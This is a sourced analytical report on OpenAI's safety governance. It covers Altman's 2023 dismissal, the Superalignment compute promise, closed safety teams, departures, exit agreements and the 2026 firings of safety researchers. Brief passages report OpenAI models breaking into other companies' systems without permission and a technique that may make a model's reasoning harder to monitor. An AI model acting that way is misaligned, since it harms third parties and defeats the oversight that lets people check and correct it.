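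The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for the new board, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. In its summary of the review, OpenAI said the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale found that the directors had acted because of a loss of trust, not because they were worried about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or what it had told investors and customers.

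WilmerHale had far more evidence than any outsider, but its review has two weaknesses. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot tell whether the firm thought Altman had misled the directors. And the committee that hired the firm included Taylor and Summers, who joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had proposed him as a director before the crisis and Taylor himself had mentioned their many connections. Sutskever knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence.

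The review's conclusion is less favorable to Altman than it first appears. WilmerHale said that the 17 November announcement, which questioned his candor, accurately described the board's reasons. It therefore agreed that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted what Altman told them. After the review, Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024).

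Murati's testimony also helps Altman. She was the source of much of the evidence against him, yet she described her criticism as "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to stay. A list of complaints she wrote in September 2022, long before any lawsuit could have influenced it, supports her account. It is mostly about constant panic, changing priorities and Altman going around her. She also complained about commercial pressure, writing that OpenAI's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how it got there, but she didn't present this as a safety problem.

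### Legal power and usable power

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay, investors provide money or Microsoft take their side. They therefore lacked usable power, meaning the ability to dismiss him without wrecking what they were trying to protect.

Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to resign believable. Nadella testified that he had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other". Signing the staff's letter committed nobody to leaving, though, because the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and some probably signed because everyone around them had.

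The offer might have been very expensive to honor. During the crisis Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including the shares Sutskever already owned. Even the lower figure is nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Microsoft might not have paid the full amount, but the directors could find out only by letting the staff leave.

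Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology. During the crisis, Nadella said Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He later said he was referring to computing power, products and access to the models, and was trying to reassure customers who feared that everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared. Zilis found the remark "terrifying" because it suggested that Microsoft had complete control.

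The investors also had a financial reason to want Altman back. According to Fortune (2023), the venture capital firms' stakes could become worthless without him and Brockman. Its reporter understood that one of the firms had helped draft the staff's letter.

Under OpenAI's structure, the independent directors held no shares, which left them without rich allies when investors and employees both wanted Altman back. In an ordinary company, directors who dismiss a chief executive usually act for the shareholders and can expect them to fund the successor.

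The same structure gave employees shares whose value depended on the business continuing to grow. $25 billion divided among 770 people averages more than $30 million each, though the real distribution must have been very uneven. Money doesn't explain everyone's behavior. Sutskever had about $4 billion in shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, and he testified that he hadn't been worried about losing them. He said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed".

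The executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Employees repeated a version of this remark in their letter as evidence against the board. She had a point in principle, because a charity with OpenAI's mission might serve it by closing a company that had become dangerous. A board that would never accept the loss of the company also couldn't credibly stand up to staff who threatened to leave. Sutskever agreed that destroying OpenAI could be right in extreme circumstances, but said it was "definitely" not right in these.

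Microsoft's offer weakened Toner's argument. AI development might have slowed if the staff had scattered, but by moving together to Microsoft they could have continued much the same work without a charity in charge.

A hypothetical calculation shows how the same directors could reasonably dismiss Altman on Thursday and take him back on Tuesday. Suppose they value OpenAI under a trustworthy new chief executive at 100 points, OpenAI under Altman at 60, and the whole staff working for Microsoft at 20. If the staff will stay with probability *q*, dismissing him has an expected value of 100*q* + 20(1 − *q*) points, which is more than 60 only if *q* is above one half. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way", so he must have thought on Thursday that most would stay. By Monday night, 97% of employees had signed the letter.

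### Structure, preparation or motive?

The directors failed partly because they prepared poorly. WilmerHale found that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. The directors had a memo listing many alleged incidents but published none of them, so employees had to choose between backing a leader they knew and believing an accusation without details.

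The directors had also failed to secure the support of Murati, whom they appointed chief executive in Altman's place. She had supplied much of the evidence against him, so she could have told the staff that the directors had good reasons. Toner described her as "remarkably passive" and uninterested in telling her team that she had influenced the decision. Murati had waited to see how the wind blew, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said the board had not followed a process that could be trusted, and she had pressed it for a fuller justification. Both accounts may be true, but the directors should have found out whether she would support the dismissal before they appointed her.

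More openness would have been risky. If the board had investigated for a month and consulted Microsoft, Altman would almost certainly have heard about it, and he might have rallied the staff and investors before the vote instead of after it. Secrecy allowed the directors to complete the vote but left them with no supporters afterward. They could have reduced this problem by preparing a detailed public explanation in advance and reaching a firm agreement with a successor.

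A well-prepared board would have had a better chance of winning, since some employees might have changed their minds after reading the evidence. But the share sale would still have been in danger, and Microsoft would still have wanted to keep the team together. The structure gave the directors no way to offset either pressure. Bad preparation probably explains why almost nobody took the directors' side, but they could not survive without the staff's support because the structure was weak.

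Some people conclude instead that the dismissal had little to do with safety and so reveals little about safety commitments. Murati's testimony and the WilmerHale review support this view, as does Toner's description of the cause as a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and resistance to oversight (quoted in Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). No director has testified that Altman was about to release a model that would cause a catastrophe.

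Half of the incidents McCauley confirmed concerned safety reviews. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior did not help with "any grand goal", such as building AGI safely. The directors' complaint was that they could not rely on Altman to tell them whether a product had passed its checks, so WilmerHale could be right that no product worried them. They needed accurate information to use any of their other powers over safety.

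Altman's dismissal in November 2023 tested the nonprofit's control over the company, but it is weak evidence of whether a board could stop a dangerous model. Employees might have reacted very differently if the board had halted a release because of alarming test results, rather than removing a popular leader without explanation. Halting one release would also have threatened the company less, and Altman could have kept his job.

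### The terms of Altman's return

Altman testified that he agreed to return to OpenAI only on certain conditions. A key one was that the old board be replaced by a stable one that "would work with me". Altman therefore helped decide who would supervise him, although D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, kept his seat.

In March 2024 the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, gave Altman back his seat and added three directors with experience of running or advising large organizations. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which could make it less dependent than the old board on what executives chose to tell it. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she had worried the replacement directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

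By the time of the trial, Altman was chief executive of both the nonprofit and the company it oversees. Musk's lawyer asked whether he could fire himself if he misbehaved. Altman at first resisted the question, then said he had "no present intent of doing so."

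## Did OpenAI's safety teams get the resources and authority they were promised?

OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, but by most accounts the Superalignment team, which did this research, got a small fraction of that. Sutskever, who co-led the team, lost his board seat when Altman returned and never went back to work at the company. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, six months after Altman's return.

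### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it warned that AI smarter than people could lead to human extinction and said it had no way to control such a system. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (computing power, mostly time on specialized chips) to the problem over four years. This looked more binding than most safety promises because it specified an amount and a time period, and because OpenAI could have used the same chips to train better models or serve paying customers.

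Six people who knew how the team worked told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI never gave it the promised compute. The team got far less through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

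Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for its research.

Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after the board dismissed Altman, because Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Either way, the promise did little to protect the team, which had to argue for chips every quarter as other teams did.

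Kahn's sources were anonymous and sympathetic to the team, and people who lose a dispute over resources tend to think the decision was unfair. Other teams at OpenAI presumably had requests refused too, but the fixed share was meant to spare safety research from competing with them. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and it does not appear to have published figures that contradict the sources.

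### How the wording weakened the promise

One of the sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, so the promise covered 20 units, and that OpenAI's total then tripled every year.

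| Date | OpenAI's total | Share if safety research has 20 units each year | Share if it has 5 units each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.56% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.74% | 0.19% |
| July 2027 | 8,100 | 0.25% | 0.06% |

After four years, the promised "20%" is about a quarter of one percent of OpenAI's total. OpenAI could give up even less by waiting. If it provided one unit a year for three years and the other 17 in the fourth, those 17 would never be more than 0.63% of its total. Under that schedule, a team that closed after ten months would have received almost nothing, and OpenAI could say that it still had three years to provide the rest.

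The example also makes the refusals harder to excuse. If OpenAI's computing power was growing at close to this rate, the promise, even on the most generous reading, would have required less than a tenth of it by the middle of 2024.

OpenAI could also meet its commitment without giving the Superalignment team the full 20%, because it had promised the compute for work on the problem rather than to the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. Compute that other groups used for related research could therefore count toward the 20%, and only OpenAI would know how much they used.

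Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in May 2024 that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted to focus more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to control future ones. That is a defensible approach to safety research, but it doesn't address the complaint about chips. That August, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company.

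This differed from the promise of the previous July, though Altman presented it as the same one. In 2023 OpenAI had said that the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe. Under Altman's version, those efforts could count toward the 20%. OpenAI would have had to do much of that work anyway, since customers don't want a chatbot that insults them or helps criminals.

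OpenAI therefore broke the promise as most readers would have understood it in 2023, though nobody could prove a breach on the loosest reading. The promise may still have done some good. It probably helped the team recruit, and in December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But if the team got 1–2% of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, that was less than half of what it was promised, even on the reading of 5% a year.

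### Did OpenAI dissolve four safety teams?

Critics often describe Superalignment as the first of several safety teams that OpenAI dissolved. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists four: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The teams did different work, and OpenAI disputes that it closed Preparedness.

| Team | Main work | What happened | Where the work or staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
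| Superalignment | Research on controlling future AI | Closed, May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for AGI | Closed, October 2024 | Other departments |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission | Closed, February 2026 | Other teams |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | Lost its single head, July 2026 | Leaders for each type of risk |

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team to its broader research. The company came closest to giving a reason when it said it preferred testing current models to theorizing about future ones.

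OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, says the team's job was to think about policies for both OpenAI and society at large. OpenAI offered to support Brundage's research outside the company, but it does not seem to have explained why the team could not continue under someone else.

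Mission Alignment was a small team OpenAI created in September 2024 to help employees and the public understand its mission. OpenAI described the closure as a routine reorganization, moved the staff to other teams and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam has since left. Losing the team may have weakened OpenAI's culture, but it was not responsible for finding out whether a model was dangerous.

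In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, as part of "streamlining" before its stock market listing. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the original report and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

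*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) compared the two accounts at a time when the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had divided responsibility by subject among senior staff, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. They disagreed about whether this arrangement still counted as a team. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said OpenAI made the change because more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards, and that it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

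OpenAI had spread this work across teams before. In April 2025 a spokesperson said that several teams already shared it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. By then the team had lost two heads in nine months. OpenAI had moved Aleksander Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change publicly. This turnover may have mattered more than the team's formal status, since a new head needs time to learn which objections executives will take seriously. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

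The critics' list also gets some of the timing wrong. The *OpenAI Report Card* says in one place that OpenAI dissolved all four teams after its October 2025 restructuring, but two of them had closed in 2024. It also says Preparedness ended just before the Hugging Face hack, but the reported change came after OpenAI had disclosed the hack. It is fairer to say that OpenAI closed two teams working on the long-term risks of AI and one that explained its mission, and broke up the leadership of a fourth.

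### What the closures meant inside OpenAI

Safety work can be moved to other teams on an organization chart while much of it stops in practice. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and was on its AGI Readiness team, gave the best evidence on this when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness at the 2026 trial.

Campbell's team studied the risks of AGI and worried particularly that a few companies might control too much of it. When OpenAI closed the team, it let members look for other jobs in the company. Campbell found none that would let her do the work she cared about, and about half the team left, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report. She told the jury that OpenAI would find it "difficult to achieve the mission" without such work.

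Her account agrees with what she wrote when she left in 2024, long before the trial. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* quotes her farewell message, in which she said she could pursue safe AGI "more effectively externally" after the closure. Piedmont Exedra's coverage of her testimony reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also close Superalignment, but this appears to be a mistake, since OpenAI had closed it that May.

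Campbell also said that xAI, Musk's own company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. In November 2023 she had signed the letter demanding Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her views support OpenAI's defenders when they compare it with other companies, but her complaint was that OpenAI had become more focused on products since she joined.

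When OpenAI's side asked whether developing AI required massive computing power, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her team's policy research needed very little computing power, so OpenAI could have kept the team for the cost of some salaries. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain this closure, though it might explain Superalignment's problems.

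### Who could advise, test or block

None of the four teams seems to have had the power to stop a release. OpenAI promised the Superalignment team compute and freedom to do research, but not a say over products. AGI Readiness could advise, and Preparedness could test models and design safeguards. Preparedness had more influence because executives would find it awkward to release a model after their own staff had reported a serious danger.

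OpenAI's deployment safety board could review only what executives sent it, so GPT-4 Turbo might have gone unreviewed if Murati had not checked Altman's claim that it didn't need the board's review.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that by April 2025 the company had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group" (SAG), a committee of employees. Safety staff test a model and report their findings. The SAG then considers how dangerous the model is and which safeguards it needs, and makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject. Above them, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release.

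The SAG therefore has a regular place in decisions, unlike the teams OpenAI closed, but it can only advise, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained. Still, overruling a formal recommendation is harder than ignoring a researcher's email, especially if the board's committee sees the recommendation. The difference depends on whether the SAG's members are willing to give unwelcome advice.

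Outsiders can't judge that easily. The framework OpenAI published in April 2025 didn't name the group's members, although the spokesperson identified the chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. The group's leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Rotation could stop one person from getting too comfortable with the executives, but it also gives a chair who will soon need another job in the same company a reason not to annoy them.

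Secrecy could also make the group less effective inside OpenAI. One former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", which made it hard to know what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises and who was responsible. Staff who don't know that a promise was broken can't object to it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o the same week Leike resigned. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the launch followed a rushed week of testing. "We basically failed at the process," one insider said, according to techyes.pages.dev.

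OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team said the week was long enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them. Both accounts could be true, since the testers could have run every test on their list and still had little time to investigate anything strange. For example, if the tests take five days and the launch is on the seventh, a worrying result on day five leaves two days to repeat the test, find the cause and fix it.

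No public evidence shows that GPT-4o was dangerous in the ways these tests were designed to detect, or that the testers asked for a delay and executives refused. The episode is weak evidence that OpenAI released an unsafe model, but better evidence about who had authority over the schedule. Under a binding process, the launch date would have depended on the test results.

The dispute resumed a year later, in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not very fair and that its practices "continue to be really rigorous". Faster testing isn't always worse, since automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, but OpenAI was also reducing the scope of its tests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, was broadly happy with the new framework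 OpenAI released that month, but he pointed out that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to be good at dangerous tasks. Those tests show what a determined criminal might get out of a model, and they take extra time and compute.

### Can safety staff restrain leaders from inside other teams?

OpenAI has been moving its safety staff closer to the people who build its models. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

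There is a good case for placing safety researchers on development teams. They can see a problem during training, when it is easier to fix, and they don't have to ask another department for access to the model. The Superalignment team was separate, with a famous leader and a public promise of resources, but executives still turned down its requests for computing power.

OpenAI also made its two most expensive safety decisions after the reorganization, when it slowed Astra in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Jain, whose staff were by then part of the research organization, publicly explained the second decision. The Hugging Face hack had put OpenAI under so much pressure by then that the new structure may have contributed little to these decisions, but it clearly didn't prevent them.

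The arrangement is riskier when safety and speed conflict. A researcher on a product team may depend for promotion on a manager whose main goal is to launch on time. When the head of a separate safety team loses an argument over such a conflict, at least two executives know about it. Glaese is responsible for both research progress and safety, so she can settle the conflict herself, and the SAG or the board may never hear about it.

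Dividing the work by subject can also hide dangers that span more than one subject. One group might find that a model is good at hacking, and another that it sometimes ignores instructions. Each finding might look manageable alone, but a model with both traits could break into other companies' systems without permission, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Constantin objected that under the new arrangement no single team has the whole picture. Jain and the SAG can still combine the findings, but only if each group reports its doubts as well as its conclusions.

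A combined structure could work well if the safety staff kept their own budget, reported to a manager outside the product teams, and sent their test results directly to the SAG. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether it meets these conditions. Spreading the staff out also makes a broken promise harder to notice. Leike could say publicly that his team was short of compute because he led a single team whose budget could be compared with the promised 20%. If OpenAI now gave safety research less than it had promised, the shortfall would be spread across many groups, and perhaps no employee could see all of it.

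## What do the departures and dismissals of safety staff show?

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's safety work has come from people who quit or were dismissed. Leike, for example, complained publicly about the compute shortage only after he had resigned. The people who left gave quite different reasons, and some gave none, though critics often count these exits as a measure of how unsafe the company is.

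### What people said when they left

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020, and several colleagues joined him over the next few months to found Anthropic. OpenAI said at the time that the group wanted to do more research and less product development. Amodei has since said that they believed safety work had to grow along with the models, and that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision for a company. He has denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Many people describe the split as a protest over safety, which is a reasonable inference, but ambitious researchers who wanted to run their own laboratory might have left even without a disagreement over safety.

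Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 and wrote that he had lost confidence that it would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Fortune (2024) reported his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks, and said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish.

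Sutskever and Leike, who had led the same team, announced their departures within hours of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", though six months earlier he had tried to remove Altman for lying. He may have changed his mind, but OpenAI's exit papers also gave shareholders like him a strong reason not to criticize the company.

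Brundage's farewell in October 2024 was friendlier than Leike's and in some ways more worrying. He wanted more independence and found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026 after five years at the company and does not seem to have publicly explained why. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* places the reorganization of the safety teams before his exit in one sentence and after it in another, so it isn't clear which led to which. Fortune (2026) notes that he left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face hack, but no public evidence links the two.

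| Who left | When | Reason they gave | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 2020–21 | A different vision of how to develop AI | Founded Anthropic |
| Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Lost confidence in OpenAI | Research and campaigning |
| Sutskever | May 2024 | A new project; praised OpenAI | Founded a rival laboratory |
| Leike | May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | Joined Anthropic |
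| Brundage | October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | Policy research |
| Heidecke | July 2026 | None in public | Not announced |

Leike's statement is the most useful of these as evidence, because others could check his claim and Kahn's six sources later supported it. Kokotajlo's is the best evidence of sincerity, because he was prepared to lose a lot of money to make it.

### The exit agreements

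On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox one reason former OpenAI employees so rarely criticized the company. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits, and staff earned the right to keep these units gradually over several years. When someone left, OpenAI asked them to sign a release that banned them for life from criticizing the company and from telling anyone that the ban existed. According to the paperwork, if they did not sign within 60 days, they would lose units they had already earned. In two cases Piper reviewed, the offer expired after seven days.

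Even people who kept their units might not be able to sell them. OpenAI was a private company, so employees could usually sell units only in sales that it organized, and its documents allowed it to exclude people from those sales. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he was embarrassed and "did not know this was happening". Piper then published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the employees' units, and those papers included the power to take units back. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to accept the release or lose their units, and Lightcap had signed the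 release itself.

Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. Kwon said OpenAI's team had noticed the problem about a month before the story broke, and he took the blame for not catching it sooner. But if Altman didn't know about the clause, he had failed to notice that he was signing a document that let OpenAI confiscate its employees' savings.

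OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week of the first article. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the ban on criticism, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them, and removed the ban from its standard exit papers. In June it said current and former employees would have the same rights in future share sales.

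The ban shows that OpenAI's leaders knew how to write a binding commitment. It was specific, a breach would be public, OpenAI could punish a breach severely, and only OpenAI could cancel the ban. None of the company's safety promises had all four properties. OpenAI says it never took anyone's units, but the threat could still deter people who believed it.

The agreements also make earlier departures hard to interpret. An employee who left before May 2024 and said nothing or praised the company may have been content or protecting their savings. Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had banned criticism of the company, and said that Anthropic would not enforce those bans against anyone raising safety concerns.

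### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called "Right to Warn". According to VentureBeat, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, and one had left DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

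- Companies should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that staff have earned.
- Employees should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Companies should allow open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

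OpenAI had already accepted most of the first principle by withdrawing its exit terms, and its new board had set up an anonymous hotline. The fourth principle would require OpenAI to give up much more. A company has legitimate secrets, including details that could help someone misuse a model, and a single employee could wrongly conclude that the other channels had failed. But without such a rule, the company decides both whether a concern is serious and whether the public may hear about it.

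In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz covers both the letter and the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document about safety and security planning that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing sensitive material. He had also sent the board a memo criticizing OpenAI's security, and said an official had told him the memo was a reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

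In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any right to a whistleblower's reward. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The regulator does not appear to have announced any action.

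If the complaint was accurate, these terms were worse than the ban on public criticism. Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties, so preventing employees from approaching them would have kept information from the outsiders best able to enforce a promise.

### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

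OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack. In a statement, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not publicly described the violations.

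The researchers replied in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they went beyond their jobs when dealing with outsiders. They also deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had reported on a technique behind Astra that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such models.

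Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and understood that senior people supported the work.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

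OpenAI and the researchers agree that all three handled information the company considered sensitive, and that two of them dealt with outsiders as part of their work. They disagree about whether the rules allowed what the researchers did. OpenAI says its policies were "clear", while the researchers say the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time".

Both could be partly right. OpenAI could have had clear rules on confidential information but not settled how they applied to METR, an outside organization it had invited in. Korbak's account also doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's denial. If he gave METR something he shouldn't have, OpenAI could sincerely believe it acted against him for breaking its information rules rather than for talking to METR.

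The claim that OpenAI punished all three for working with outside researchers doesn't fit Wang's case very well, because her dispute was about an email account. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three consider the stated reasons pretexts. Nobody outside the company can rule that out. An investigation into leaks could also have turned up several unrelated breaches, which would explain why OpenAI dismissed three people at once for different reasons. OpenAI could settle much of this by showing an independent body, such as its own Safety and Security Committee, which rules each person broke and when the company had adopted those rules.

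OpenAI's remaining employees know that it dismissed the person it had chosen to talk to METR, and that he says he was doing his job. Even if he did break a rule, uncertainty about what happened might lead cautious colleagues to tell outside evaluators less than the rules permit. Aschenbrenner had also lost his job over material he shared with outside researchers.

### The assessors OpenAI let in

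The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. METR is one of the four outside assessors OpenAI announced in November, and it will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) run.

But the arrangement is weaker than Altman's original promise. On 12 September he had said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before the two discuss anything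 substantial.

Under the publication rules quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, since a published refusal would look bad.

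OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Those are fair points about a first attempt, but the rules still make it difficult for a worried employee to speak to an assessor without the company knowing. The October dismissals had already made such contact riskier.

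### How unusual are the departures?

A list of people who left means little unless we know how many would normally leave. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures cover staff in general, not only those who worked on safety.

If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI's two-year retention of 67% means it loses about 18% of its staff a year. Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. At the company's usual rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year. The safety group lost about 14, roughly two and a half times as many.

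That is decent evidence that something was wrong in 2024, but Kokotajlo is a critic, and he decided who counted as working on AGI safety. People also leave when their managers do, so one important resignation can cause several others. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but suspected that many shared his concerns.

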